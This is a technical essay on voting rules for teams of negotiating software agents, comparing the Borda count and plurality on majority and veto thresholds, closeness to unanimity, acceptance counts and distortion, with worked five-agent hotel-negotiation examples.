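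The difference comes from Z, which no agent puts first. The three agents who prefer X rank it one place above Y, which gives X 3 more points than Y. The two who prefer Y rank it two places above X, which gives Y 4 more points than X. Without Z, X would win by three to two. A ranking doesn't show whether the two agents lose more from X than the other three lose from Y, because that depends on their utilities.

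How large a majority does an offer need to be safe? Let a share p of the agents put X first. The worst case for X is that they all put the same rival, Y, second, while everyone else puts Y first and X last. The average points per agent are then:

- for X: p(m − 1)
- for Y: p(m − 2) + (1 − p)(m − 1)

X leads by p on the first group's ballots and trails by (1 − p)(m − 1) on the others. It wins if p > (1 − p)(m − 1), which simplifies to

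p > (m − 1)/m.

With two offers, an offer is sure to win under Borda if more than half the team ranks it first. With three offers, it needs more than two thirds, so the 60% who want X are too few to guarantee that X wins. In a team of five, an offer needs four first places to be sure of winning against two or three rivals, and all five against four rivals.

The last case matters because it is the normal one in the negotiation protocol. If every agent submits a different offer, m equals n and the share (n − 1)/n is every agent but one, and only a unanimous first choice is certain to win. Suppose four of five agents rank X first and Y second, while the fifth ranks Y first and X last. X gets 4 × 4 = 16 points and Y gets 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, so the mediator draws one of the two at random, and the fifth agent, voting honestly, has an even chance of overruling the other four.

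Baharad and Nitzan (2003), in *The Borda rule, Condorcet consistency and Condorcet stability*, find that the majority needed to guarantee that a shared favourite wins under the Borda count also makes the count agree with two-way comparisons. If there are m offers and more than (m − 1)/m of the agents prefer X to Y, X gains at least one point on Y from each of them and loses at most m − 1 from each of the rest, so X finishes ahead of Y. An offer that beats every rival by such a margin wins even if hardly any agents rank it first.

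Changing the scale of points wouldn't remove the conflict, because no rule with fixed points for each place always lets a majority both elect its first choice and block its last. Kondratev and Nesterov report earlier proofs that plurality is the only such rule that always elects a majority's favourite, and plurality can also elect an offer that most agents put last.

### Groups with several favourites or several dislikes

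Most groups in a team will agree less closely than the three agents who want X. Friends who care about price may all prefer the three cheap offers to the two expensive ones but disagree about which cheap offer is best. Kondratev and Nesterov ask how large such a group must be to guarantee that one of its preferred options wins. They assume that all its members rank the same k options in their top k places, in any order.

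Under plurality, the worst case for the group is that it splits its first-place votes evenly among its k favourite proposals while all the other agents vote for the same outside proposal. If the group makes up a share q of the team, each favourite gets q/k of the votes and the outside proposal gets 1 − q. One of the favourites is therefore sure to win if q is greater than k/(k + 1).

For the Borda count, the best an outsider can do is to come first for everyone outside the group and in place k + 1 for everyone inside it. Its average points per agent are

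(1 − q)(m − 1) + q(m − k − 1).

The group's favourites are worst off if everyone else puts them in the bottom k places and they all finish level. Each then averages

q(2m − k − 1)/2 + (1 − q)(k − 1)/2.

The second expression is larger when q is greater than (2m − k − 1)/(2m). With a single favourite (k = 1), this threshold is again (m − 1)/m.

The same formulas apply to shared dislikes. If a group puts the same l offers in its bottom l places, it also puts the same m − l offers in its top places, so blocking the disliked offers is the same as electing one of the others. Substituting k = m − l gives a threshold of (m + l − 1)/(2m) for Borda and (m − l)/(m − l + 1) for plurality. The formulas reproduce Kondratev and Nesterov's tabulated values: for four offers, the Borda threshold is 75%, 62.5% and 50% for one, two and three shared favourites, and the plurality threshold is 50%, 66.7% and 75%.

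For five offers and five agents, the formulas give:

| What the group agrees on | Borda: share must exceed | Agents needed | Plurality: share must exceed | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 80% | 5 | 50% | 3 |
| The top two, and so the bottom three | 70% | 4 | 66.7% | 4 |
| The top three, and so the bottom two | 60% | 4 | 75% | 4 |
| The top four, and so the worst offer | 50% | 3 | 80% | 5 |

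Kondratev and Nesterov use "majority power" for a group's ability to elect one of its favourites and "veto power" for its ability to block the offers it likes least. Plurality makes it easy for a group to impose a favourite but hard to block a bad offer, and the Borda count does the opposite. If a group dislikes no more than half of the offers, 75% of the team is always enough to block all of those offers under Borda, while the share needed under plurality approaches 100% as the number of offers grows.

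In a team of five, the thresholds for three shared favourites look almost the same, since both rules require four agents. But the rules treat a group of three differently. Suppose agents 1 to 3 want a low price and propose E, F and G, while agents 4 and 5 propose H and J:

| Agent | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | E F G H J |
| 2 | F G E H J |
| 3 | G E F H J |
| 4 | H J E F G |
| 5 | H J G F E |

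H wins the plurality vote with two first places, though three agents prefer E, F and G to it. SSV also sends H, because agent 5 accepts H as well as its own proposal, and nobody accepts any other proposal from a teammate. Under the Borda count, E, F, G and H all score 11 points and J scores 6, so H has a one-in-four chance of being chosen. The tie depends on agents 4 and 5 ranking E, F and G so that all three get the same total. Otherwise, one of them would score more than 11 and H would lose.

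All five agents prefer H to J, so H isn't a Condorcet loser and the proof about Condorcet losers doesn't apply here. The Borda count helps the price group only by giving points for lower places.

### Should a team overrule its majority?

In the five-agent vote on X, Y and Z, three agents can reasonably complain. They form a majority, they agree completely, and their offer, X, would beat each of the others in a pairwise vote. They can argue that if all votes count equally, two ballots should not outweigh three. The result also depends on Z, an offer nobody wants to send. If the agent that proposed Z had proposed Y instead, the mediator would have listed only two offers and X would have won.

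The Borda count also gives this power to groups that don't need protection. Kondratev and Nesterov give an example with 100 voters, in which 29 rank the options a b c d, 28 rank them b a c d, 22 rank them c d a b and 21 rank them c d b a. A majority of 57 puts a and b on top, and a beats every other option head-to-head. The Borda count gives c 186 points, a 165, b 163 and d 86, so it elects c, the first choice of 43 voters and the third choice of the rest. Plurality also elects c, because the majority splits its first-place votes between a and b. The Borda count uses the full rankings but still elects c, because c gains a point from every voter for being ranked above d.

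The usual defence is that a majority's first choice may hurt the minority far more than a compromise hurts the majority. Y gives everyone a first or second choice, while X gives two agents their last. Baharad and Nitzan (2011), in *Condorcet vs. Borda in light of a dual majoritarian approach*, describe a trade-off in which a majority-decisive rule lets the majority disregard everyone else, and the Borda count reduces that problem by eroding the majority principle. Which rule is better depends on the number of options, the number of voters and how much weight one gives to each problem, which they regard as subjective.

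Nitzan and Nitzan try to settle the matter by giving both principles equal weight and comparing each rule's expected loss. When majority rule and the Borda count disagree about two options, the loss from following the majority is the Borda winner's lead in points divided by its Borda score. The loss from following the Borda count is the majority's lead in votes divided by the size of the majority. In the choice between X and Y, the loss is (7 − 6)/7, or about 0.14, under majority rule and (3 − 2)/3, or about 0.33, under the Borda count, so on this measure the three agents should get their choice. Nitzan and Nitzan also find that majority rule does better on average over possible rankings.

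However, Nitzan and Nitzan also apply the method to plurality and, oddly, find plurality better than majority rule. For that comparison they measure the strength of preferences by plurality scores, which count only first places. In the first example, choosing D, as a majority prefers, ignores A's lead in first places and gives a loss of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Choosing A gives a loss of (3 − 2)/3, or about 0.33. The method therefore favours A over D, although three of the five agents put A last and none puts D below second. The measure ignores last places, so it is a poor guide for a team that wants to avoid them, and the finding is weak evidence for plurality. The case against the Borda count is stronger, because it uses whole rankings, but it still rests on two ratios that have different units and that Nitzan and Nitzan chose to weigh equally.

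Kondratev and Nesterov name the Borda count as one of three rules that best protect minorities, because it combines low majority power with high veto power. They also argue that when a majority is large enough to decide alone, the others have less reason to take part, because they can at most influence which of the majority's favourites wins. For example, if a group of friends votes on hotels, someone who expects to lose every vote might prefer to book alone. They don't say which rule is best overall, since that depends on whose rights a society wants to protect.

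According to Barberà and Bossert, some writers put Condorcet's principle above everything else and others firmly prefer Borda's, but most are less radical, and many would accept the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Duncan Black's rule does this, and uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner. Kondratev and Nesterov recommend it to societies that care about minority rights. In the first example, Black's rule would send D, as the Borda count does. But it would also send X, which two of the five agents rank last.

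## How much agreement does a Borda winner guarantee?

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues describe SBV's level of agreement as "semi-unanimity", which they rank above SSV's plurality and just below full unanimity. The label understates the agreement required when the hotel makes an offer, since under SBV the team accepts only if every member agrees. For the team's own offers, they write only that the Borda count "entails some degree of unanimity" and that the degree is "difficult to determine". *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* repeats the "semi-unanimity" label.

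Agreement can mean several things. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues call a decision unanimous if it gives every member at least its aspiration level. Partial agreement is less clear, since it could mean that half of the agents get everything they demand or that all of them get half of it. One can also ignore aspiration levels and look at how highly the agents rank the offer, or how much their rankings of it differ. The Borda count gives a firm guarantee about average rank, but hardly any about aspiration levels.

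### Counting swaps

All the agents agree on an offer, in one sense, if they all rank it first. When they don't, one can count the changes that would get them there. A swap exchanges two neighbouring offers in one agent's ranking. If an agent ranks k offers above X, then X needs k swaps to reach the top of that ranking, and it earns m − 1 − k points from that agent. Adding over all n agents gives

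swaps needed by X = n(m − 1) − B(X)

Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016) state the same identity in *Distance rationalization of anonymous and homogeneous voting rules*. In the first five-agent example, the maximum score is 15. D has 11 points and needs 4 swaps, one from each agent that ranks it second. A has 6 points and needs 9 swaps, three from each agent that ranks it last. The offer with the highest Borda score is always the one that needs the fewest swaps.

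*Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking* credits this result to Farkas and Nitzan's 1979 comment, *The Borda Rule and Pareto Stability*. Marchant (2001), in *The Borda rule and Pareto stability*, summarises their idea as choosing the candidate the voters unanimously support or, if there is none, the one that comes closest to unanimous support. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, instead cite Nitzan (1981), *Some measures of closeness to unanimity and their implications*. The 1979 comment is the earlier source for the Borda result, but the 1981 paper also covers plurality.

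Plurality also picks the offer closest to unanimity if distance is measured by the number of agents whose rankings would have to change, rather than the number of swaps. By this measure A is closer than D, because A needs three agents to change and D needs four. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents both results. Hadjibeyli and Wilson compare counting agents to bribing voters at a fixed price each, where changing a voter's ranking by three places costs no more than changing it by one.

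Counting concessions makes sense if agents can make small ones freely. If they need a human owner's permission for every concession, the number of agents that have to ask may matter more.

The swap count can also support other rules if the team wants something other than a shared first choice. Elkind and colleagues note that Kemeny's rule uses the same distance with agreement on the whole ranking as the target, while Dodgson's rule uses it with a Condorcet winner as the target. They also show that, with a free choice of target and distance, essentially every voting rule picks the option closest to some consensus. So the Borda count does pick the option closest to unanimity in swaps, but this is a reason to use it only if swaps are a sensible measure of disagreement. They are a rough measure, because one swap can represent a larger difference in utility than another. In the Rome example, agent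 1 loses 0.11 of utility between its first choice and its second, and 0.21 between its second and its third.

Marchant tried to extend the result to rankings with ties and found that it was no longer clear how to define an obvious winner. For example, if an agent ties two offers for first place and the mediator averages their points, each offer counts as half a swap short of the top, even though the agent would be equally happy with either.

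### A guarantee of one half

With n agents and m offers, an offer's normalised Borda score is 1 − s/(n(m − 1)), where s is the number of swaps it needs and n(m − 1) is the most any offer could need. A Borda winner's normalised score is at least one half, so the winner needs at most half the maximum number of swaps. With five agents and five offers, that is at most 10 swaps out of 20, so the agents rank the winner third or better on average.

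A plurality winner can score much lower. If it has only n/m first places and every other agent ranks it last, its normalised score is 1/m, which is 0.25 with four offers and 0.1 with ten. An outright winner in a team of five needs at least two first places, so its score can't fall below 0.4, which is A's score.

One half is still a modest guarantee. The candidate offers' normalised scores always average one half, so a mediator that drew an offer at random would also get one half on average. With the Borda count, though, the winning offer never scores below one half in any single vote.

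D's normalised score of 0.73 means that D wins 73% of its comparisons with other offers, not that 73% of the team agrees to it. People sometimes read a ratio of this kind as a measure of consensus. Electowiki's *Borda count* describes a 2023 seminar at Queen's University Belfast on a possible border poll, where participants ranked seven options. The results gave each option a "consensus coefficient", its score under the modified Borda count divided by the maximum. With seven options and full ballots, the average coefficient is 4/7, or 0.57, so an option could reach that figure without any consensus behind it.

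### When a compromise and a divisive offer score the same

Suppose two agents rank three offers X, M, Y and two rank them Y, M, X. M is everyone's second choice, while X and Y are each the first choice of half the team and the last choice of the other half. All three offers still get 4 points, because an offer loses as many points for being two places lower in one ranking as for being one place lower in each of two rankings. SBV's mediator would pick one of the three at random.

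A compromise option can also lose under the Borda count. *Borda and Plurality Comparison with Regard to Compromise as a Sorites Paradox* (Hatzivelkos, 2018) begins with an example of 100 voters, of whom 51 rank the options A, B, C and 49 rank them C, B, A. A gets 102 points, B 100 and C 98. A wins, although 49 voters rank it last and nobody ranks B last.

The same thing happens in a team of five if three agents rank the offers A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. The scores are 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. In the earlier vote on X, Y and Z, three agents also agreed on a complete ranking, but the Borda count picked their second choice because the other two agents ranked it first. Here, the other two rank the compromise, B, second. Whether the Borda count picks a compromise therefore depends on how high the minority ranks it, and not only on whether everyone finds it tolerable.

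Rank variance is one measure of the spread that the score leaves out. It is the average squared distance between an offer's place in each ranking and its average place. In the first example, it is 0.16 for D and 2.16 for A. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 15 options. In one population, voters are equally likely to put a certain option in any of the 15 places. In another, half put it first and half put it last. Its average place is eighth in both, so its Borda score is the same, but its rank variance is 18.7 in the first population and 49 in the second.

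Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that calculating rank variance requires knowing how often each option comes first within every set of three, as well as the results of two-way comparisons. A mediator that got its Borda scores from separate anonymous votes on each pair of offers therefore couldn't tell whether the winner was a compromise. SBV's mediator has complete rankings, so it could calculate the rank variance, although the protocol doesn't require this.

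Rank variance also misses some differences in how voters rank an option. It is again 18.7 when 62% of voters put an option exactly in the middle, 19% put it first and 19% put it last. Another measure, by Navarrete and colleagues, takes each rival in turn and splits the voters into those who prefer the option to that rival and those who don't. It compares the option's average Borda points in the two groups, then averages the differences over all rivals. In the second example with 15 options, where half the voters put the option first, this measure reaches its maximum of 14. But Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that it also reaches 14 when 95% of voters put an option last and 5% put it first, though most people would call that option unpopular rather than divisive.

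In *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, Endriss (2025) proves that no method for identifying the most divisive proposals can meet all of certain seemingly mild requirements. He also warns against assuming that a measure of divisiveness inherits the good properties of the voting rule whose scores it uses. A team that wants to report how divided it is will have to choose a definition, much as it has to choose a voting rule.

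### Giving large distances more weight

Hatzivelkos proposes a measure that combines rank and spread. For each ranking, it counts the places between an option and the top, then raises that number to a power d greater than 1. The results are added up, and a lower total means a better compromise. If d were 1, the total would be the swap count, and the Borda winner would always have the lowest total. A higher d penalises an option more for being far down a few rankings.

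In the example with 100 voters, B is a better compromise than A at any power above about 1.03. In the team of five, where the majority is proportionally larger, the power has to exceed 1.32. Hatzivelkos compares the choice of d to the Sorites paradox, the puzzle about how many grains make a heap. If the vote is 51 to 49, B seems the right compromise, and if all 100 voters put A first, A should win. The idea of compromise doesn't determine where the answer changes, so the group has to decide, as states do when they require two thirds of parliament to amend a constitution.

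With three options, Hatzivelkos proves, a Borda winner is always at least as good a compromise as a plurality winner, whatever the power. With four or more this is no longer certain. His construction gives the following case with squared distances and 14 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 6 | A B C D |
| 5 | B C A D |
| 3 | D C A B |

A wins under plurality with six first places, while B wins the Borda count by 27 points to 26. But B's squared distances from first place add up to 33 and A's to 32, because three voters put B last and nobody puts A last. The margin is tiny, and the proof doesn't show that such cases are common. In both five-agent examples with clear compromises, the Borda winner, D, does far better than A, with a total of 4 against 27.

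### How many agents would accept the winner?

The negotiation-team papers define unanimity by aspiration levels, so the most direct test of semi-unanimity is to count the agents that would accept the joint offer in the round when the team sends it. SBV's agents don't vote on whether to accept the offer, but SSV's acceptance test works for the same offers. Under it, an agent accepts the offers it ranks at or above its own proposal and, unless it values two offers equally, rejects the rest. The results below follow from these published rules, though Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues don't derive them.

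Here is a team of five with five candidate offers. The rankings are the same in both cases, but different agents made the proposals.

| Agent | Ranking, best first | Case 1: proposes | Accepts | Case 2: proposes | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P Q R S T | P | P | R | P, Q, R |
| 2 | P R Q S T | R | P, R | S | P, R, Q, S |
| 3 | P S Q R T | S | P, S | T | all five |
| 4 | Q R S T P | Q | Q | P | all five |
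| 5 | T Q S R P | T | T | Q | T, Q |

Q wins the Borda count with 14 points, ahead of P with 12, R with 10, S with 9 and T with 5. In case 1, only agent 4, which proposed Q, accepts it. Three agents accept P, so SSV would send P. In case 2, all five agents accept Q.

In both cases, the mediator publishes the same five offers and receives the same five rankings, and Q's normalised score is 0.70. The same rankings are compatible with one acceptance or with five, so no formula that uses only the rankings can calculate the degree of unanimity in this sense. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues were right that the degree is hard to determine.

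The Borda count guarantees that at least one agent accepts the joint offer, because the joint offer is always one of the candidate offers and the agent that proposed it accepts it. Case 1 shows that this agent may be the only one. In the Rome example, which uses actual prices and fees, B wins the Borda vote and only agent 2 accepts it. RE also guarantees acceptance by only one agent.

SSV has the same minimum, because each agent might accept only its own proposal. But SSV always sends an offer with the highest acceptance count, so for any given set of candidate offers, SBV's choice can never have more acceptances than SSV's and may have fewer. On this measure, the labels put the two strategies in the wrong order for making offers. This doesn't show which strategy gets more acceptances over a whole negotiation, because agents choose their proposals partly for closeness to the team's last joint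 offer. After one different choice, the agents may be voting on different offers under the two strategies.

### How far the Borda count can miss

Case 1 is the worst possible case of its kind for five agents with five different offers. Suppose four agents accepted P, while only Q's proposer accepted Q. Q does best if its proposer is the one agent that rejects P. P's proposer ranks P at least one place above Q. The other three agents that accept P must rank their own proposals between P and Q, so each ranks P at least two places above Q. P therefore gains at least 7 points on Q from these four agents, while Q gains at most 4 on P from its own proposer, so Q would lose.

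When three agents accept P, its lead over Q among them can be as small as 5 points. The other two agents can give Q a lead of 7, so Q can beat P, as in case 1. The same reasoning shows that in a larger team of n agents, up to n − 2 (eight in a team of ten) can accept an offer that loses to one accepted only by its proposer.

The Borda count can even pass over an offer that everyone accepts:

| Agent | Ranking, best first | Proposes | Accepts P? | Accepts Q? |
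|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q R S T P | P | yes | yes |
| 2 | P Q R S T | Q | yes | yes |
| 3 | P R Q S T | R | yes | no |
| 4 | P S Q R T | S | yes | no |
| 5 | Q R S P T | T | yes | yes |

Q wins the Borda count by 15 points to 13, although two agents reject it and nobody rejects P. SSV would send P. P loses under Borda because agents 1 and 5 rank Q far above P, even though they would accept either offer.

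A proposal can have a high Borda score even if few agents accept it. Suppose five agents each rank their own proposal first, and the four who didn't propose Q all rank it second. Q gets 16 out of 20 points, but only its proposer accepts it. More generally, when n agents make n different proposals, a proposal that only one agent accepts can have a normalised score as high as 1 − 1/n.

The score alone guarantees more acceptances only when it is close to the maximum. An agent that rejects an offer ranks at least its own proposal above it, so each rejection lowers the offer's score by at least one point from the maximum. With five agents and five offers, 17 points guarantee two acceptances, 18 guarantee three, 19 guarantee four and 20 guarantee all five.

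Q may still be the best compromise available in the example where it is every agent's first or second choice. An agent's aspiration level is what it demands in that round, not the least it would ever accept, and every agent expects to lower its demands later. A low acceptance count is more worrying when another offer has a high one, as in case 1, or when the deadline is near.

### When the hotel says yes

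Under SBV, any team member can veto a contract that the hotel proposes, but if the team proposes the same contract and the hotel accepts, the negotiation ends without another vote.

In round 10 of the Rome example, B is worth 0.49 to agent 1 and 0.51 to agent 3. If the hotel had proposed B in that round, both agents would have voted no and the team would have refused, because agents compare the hotel's offers with their aspiration level for the next round, which is 0.56. But under the Borda count, the mediator sends B to the hotel as the team's own offer. The hotel in the example would turn it down, but a more generous hotel could accept it, and agents 1 and 3 would be bound by a deal that either could have vetoed if the hotel had proposed it.

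The gap matters most at the deadline. By then, each agent's aspiration level has fallen to its reservation utility, so an agent that doesn't accept the joint offer would be better off with no deal. Suppose agent 1 then proposes a price of 504 dollars and concedes everything else. This offer is worth 0.20 to agent 1, which matches its reservation utility, but only 0.10 to agent 2 and 0.12 to agent 3. If those two also have reservation utilities of 0.20, the offer wins the vote, and the hotel accepts it, both end up worse off than if the negotiation had failed. SBV's rule for making offers doesn't prevent this, and it could happen to up to n − 1 agents in a team of n.

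### Why one figure won't fit a whole negotiation

A negotiation team creates new options in every round, and the number of options can change, whereas most elections fix the candidates before anyone votes. At t = 0, every friend demands a utility of 1, which only one offer provides: 210 dollars, no cancellation fee, payment on departure and a 20% bar discount. All the friends propose this offer, so the mediator lists only one option and the team agrees completely. As their demands fall, the friends can give up different things, and each may soon propose a different offer.

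The number of offers can decide the result even if nobody's preferences change. Starting from case 1, suppose that agents replace their own proposals one by one with offers that a teammate has already made:

| Change | Offers listed | Points for P | Points for Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 12 | 14 | Q wins |
| Agent 2 proposes P instead of R | 4 | 9 | 10 | Q wins |
| Agent 3 also proposes P, instead of S | 3 | 6 | 6 | P and Q tie |
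| Agent 5 also proposes Q, instead of T | 2 | 3 | 2 | P wins |

Three agents prefer P to Q in every row, and two prefer Q to P. Only the number of offers between them changes.

Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, considers this kind of sensitivity a severe problem. He criticises the Borda count for reacting strongly to minor variants of an option and to options that are worse for everyone than some other option. Z, which kept X from winning the vote on X, Y and Z, was worse for everyone than another option in this way. Nehring traces the problem to the equal weight the Borda count gives every rival in its comparisons, and proposes weights that depend on the voters' rankings.

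Minor variants are probably common in the hotel negotiations. The agents all try to stay close to the same two earlier offers, so their proposals may differ by only a few dollars or days. Exact copies should be rarer after the opening, except among agents with the same weights and reservation utility.

Aspiration levels change too. In the Rome example, they fall from 0.60 in round 10 to 0.48 in round 13. Only one friend accepts offer B in round 10, but all three would accept it if someone proposed it again in round 13, even though their preferences among A, B and C would be the same. Joint offers don't necessarily become more acceptable over time, because the agents also lower the value of what they propose. A new offer in round 13 may again be acceptable only to its proposer.

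An average of the normalised scores over a negotiation would be hard to interpret because it would mix votes on two offers with votes on five and leave out the agents' changing demands.

### What the mediator can certify after a vote

The mediator has the complete rankings, so for each vote it can still calculate exactly how many swaps the joint offer needs, how many agents rank it last and how much its places vary. It can also calculate a minimum number of acceptances. Agents that rank the joint offer first all accept it, as do agents that proposed it, so the number of acceptances is at least the size of the larger group.

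The mediator needs one more piece of information to count acceptances exactly. The agents could mark the offers they accept in their rankings, but this would reveal more than necessary. The lowest-ranked offer that an agent accepts is normally its own proposal, so the mediator could match every ranking to a proposal and learn more about that agent's weights. It is better to run the Borda vote first and then ask each agent for a yes or no on the winner alone. The team already votes this way on every offer from the hotel.

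For Q, the mediator could report the following:

| What it can report | What it needs | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps needed to make Q everyone's first choice | Borda score | 6 of a possible 20 | 6 of a possible 20 |
| Agents that rank Q last | Rankings | 0 | 0 |
| Rank variance | Rankings | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Minimum number of acceptances | Rankings and proposals | 1 | 1 |
| Exact number of acceptances | A yes or no from each agent | 1 | 5 |

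A second yes-or-no question could ask whether each agent prefers the joint offer to no deal. Near the deadline, agents would answer both questions in almost the same way. Earlier, the second question would separate agents that are waiting for a better offer from agents that the offer would harm. Both questions depend on honest answers, as the Borda vote does, and an agent that hopes for a better offer has a reason to say no. But if the agents are truthful, the team in case 1 learns, before it sends the offer to the hotel, that only one of its five members accepts it.

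## What is lost when agents report only rankings?

In the vote on X, Y and Z, the Borda count chose Y by 7 points to 6, although three of the five agents ranked X first. Whether Y was a good choice depends on how much each offer is worth to the agents, which their rankings don't show. Here are two sets of utilities that would both produce those rankings:

| | Case 1: X | Y | Z | Case 2: X | Y | Z |
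|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of agents 1 to 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Each of agents 4 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total utility** | **4.0** | **1.5** | **1.1** | **1.8** | **3.65** | **1.0** |
| **Lowest utility** | **0.5** | **0.1** | **0** | **0** | **0.55** | **0** |

In case 1, Y is a poor choice. X has more than twice the total, and every agent gets at least 0.5 from it, while three agents get only 0.1 from Y. In case 2, Y has twice the total of X, and X would leave two agents with nothing. The mediator receives the same five rankings in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings can't choose X in one and Y in the other. The Borda count makes the worse choice in case 1, and plurality does so in case 2.

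Case 1 is an exception to Maskin's argument that a wider gap in a ranking probably reflects a larger difference in value. Agents 4 and 5 rank Z between Y and X, but lose only 0.1 if the team sends X instead of Y. Agents 1 to 3 rank X directly above Y, but lose 0.9 if the team sends Y instead of X.

### The worst case

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced a measure of this loss. They had software agents in mind, which usually have an exact utility for every option even when the election uses only their rankings. The measure, called distortion, is the largest possible value of

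(total utility of the best offer) / (total utility of the chosen offer)

over all utilities that fit the rankings. A distortion of 1 means that the chosen offer is certain to have the highest total. The distortion of a voting rule is its largest value over all possible rankings as well.

The measure needs some limit on utilities, or one agent could value an offer at a million and outweigh everybody else. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, assume that each agent's utilities for the options add up to 1, which gives all agents equal weight. The utilities in the table don't add up to 1, but rescaling them to do so wouldn't change which offer is best in either case.

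Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* that, with this limit, there is always a worst case in which each agent divides its utility equally among its top few options and gives the rest nothing. If the mediator sends Y, the worst case is that agents 1 to 3 value only X, while agents 4 and 5 value all three offers equally. X then totals 3 2/3 and Y totals 2/3, a ratio of 5.5. If the mediator sends X, the worst case is that agents 1 to 3 value all three offers equally, while agents 4 and 5 value only Y. Y then totals 3 and X totals 1, a ratio of 3. A mediator that wanted to minimize the worst-case ratio would therefore send X.

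The team could do better by drawing lots. Ebadian and colleagues give a linear program that finds the lottery with the lowest distortion for any set of rankings. Under the best lottery here, the team sends X about 55% of the time and Y about 45%, which reduces the worst ratio to 1.58 when the ratio is calculated from the chosen offer's expected total.

The same calculation gives an awkward result for the first five-agent example, in which four agents put D second and three put A last. D's worst ratio is 9, because the four agents that put it second might value only their favourites, which would leave D with 0.25 from agent 5 while A has 2.25. A's worst ratio is only 5, because A has two first places and its total can't fall below 0.5.

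The Borda winner's ratio can grow without limit as the team grows. Suppose an odd number n of agents rank the offers X, M and Y. One agent ranks them M X Y. Half of the others rank them X M Y, and the other half Y M X. M wins the Borda count with n + 1 points, against n for X and n − 1 for Y. If the first agent values all three offers equally and the others value only their favourites, M's total value is 1/3 for any team size, while X's is (n − 1)/2 + 1/3. The ratio of X's total to M's is 7 with five agents and 151 with 101.

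With four offers, the ratio can be infinite even in a team of five. If two agents rank A first, two rank B first, one ranks C first and all five rank M second, M wins the Borda count with 10 points, even though it could be worth nothing to any of them.

### Why plurality's loss has a limit

First places guarantee some utility, so a plurality winner can't be worthless. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, give a short proof that its distortion is at most m²:

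1. With n agents and m offers, the winner has at least n/m first places.
2. Each agent that ranks it first values it at 1/m or more, because an agent's utilities average 1/m and its favourite can't be below the average.
3. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m².
4. No offer can have a total above n, so the ratio is at most n ÷ (n/m²) = m².

No rule that always picks a single winner has a guarantee that is better by more than a constant factor. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a vote in which m − 2 options share the first places equally and the other two share the second places. If the rule picks an option with first places, its supporters may value all the options equally, while half of the voters value their second choice as much as their first. The ratio is then of order m². If the rule picks one of the other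 two, that option may be worth nothing to anyone.

Plurality's worst case is less severe in a small team than m² suggests. With five agents and five offers, m² is 25, but the ratio of the best offer's total value to an outright winner's never exceeds 6. It can reach 13.5 if the agents name five different favourites and the mediator draws one at random. The chosen offer might then be worth 0.2 to its one supporter and nothing to the rest, while a rival is worth 1 to one agent, 0.5 to three others and 0.2 to the last. Ebadian and colleagues find that when there are only a few options, the exact figures are much better than the general bounds and sometimes point to different rules, although the rules they compare choose winners by lottery.

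### The average case

The Borda count does much better when judged by expected total utility instead of the worst case. Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, found it "markedly more effective" than plurality with three or more candidates, and essentially as good as any voting system when there are many candidates. Weber assumed that each voter's utility for each candidate is drawn independently and uniformly from some interval. Under the same assumption, Boutilier and colleagues prove that no rule based on rankings has a higher expected total than the Borda count, for any number of agents.

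They proved that the best rule scores each place by the average utility of an offer in that place. If an agent's utilities for three offers are random numbers between 0 and 1, its first choice is worth 0.75 on average, its second 0.5 and its last 0.25. These values are equally spaced, as Borda had to assume. For the five rankings of X, Y and Z, the expected total utilities are 2.75 for X, 3 for Y and 1.75 for Z, so Y is the best choice if the team knows only the rankings.

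Under other distributions, the average drop in utility from one place to the next can vary. If the agents' utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that distribution treats all offers alike, the best rule still awards points by place, but those points may differ from Borda's. X would have a higher expected total than Y if the average drop from first to second place were more than twice the average drop from second to third.

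Boutilier and colleagues also measured how much the Borda count loses. In 1,000 random votes for each of several group sizes, the best option's total value averaged less than 1.01 times the Borda winner's and never exceeded 1.1 times. Smaller groups lost more. With real ratings of eight jokes by groups of 100 people, the average ratio was below 1.009. A scoring rule fitted to other groups' ratings did slightly worse than the Borda count because it fit those groups too closely.

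A high total can still leave one member with a bad result. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) works out the best points in large groups for other goals, such as maximizing the product of the agents' utilities, which falls sharply if any agent gets very little. With three offers and the same uniform utilities, the formula gives 3, 2 and 0 points, so second place is worth two thirds of first place instead of half, as in the Borda count. Y would then beat X by 12 points to 9. If only the lowest utility matters, the best rule is inverse plurality, which counts only last places.

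### Which result matters for a small team?

Neither model fits the hotel negotiations closely. The average-case result assumes that every ranking is equally likely and that agents' preferences are unrelated, which Boutilier and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. The worst-case result allows utilities that can't occur under the negotiation protocol, in which every candidate offer is worth the aspiration level to the agent that proposed it.

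The agents' aspiration levels limit the loss under any voting rule. Suppose all n agents have the same aspiration level s. The joint offer has a total value of at least s. The best candidate offer is worth s to its proposer and at most 1 to each of the others, so its total value is at most 1 + (n − 1)/s times that of the joint offer. For five agents, this limit is about 7.7 when s is 0.6 and 21 when s is 0.2. It disappears only if s falls to zero.

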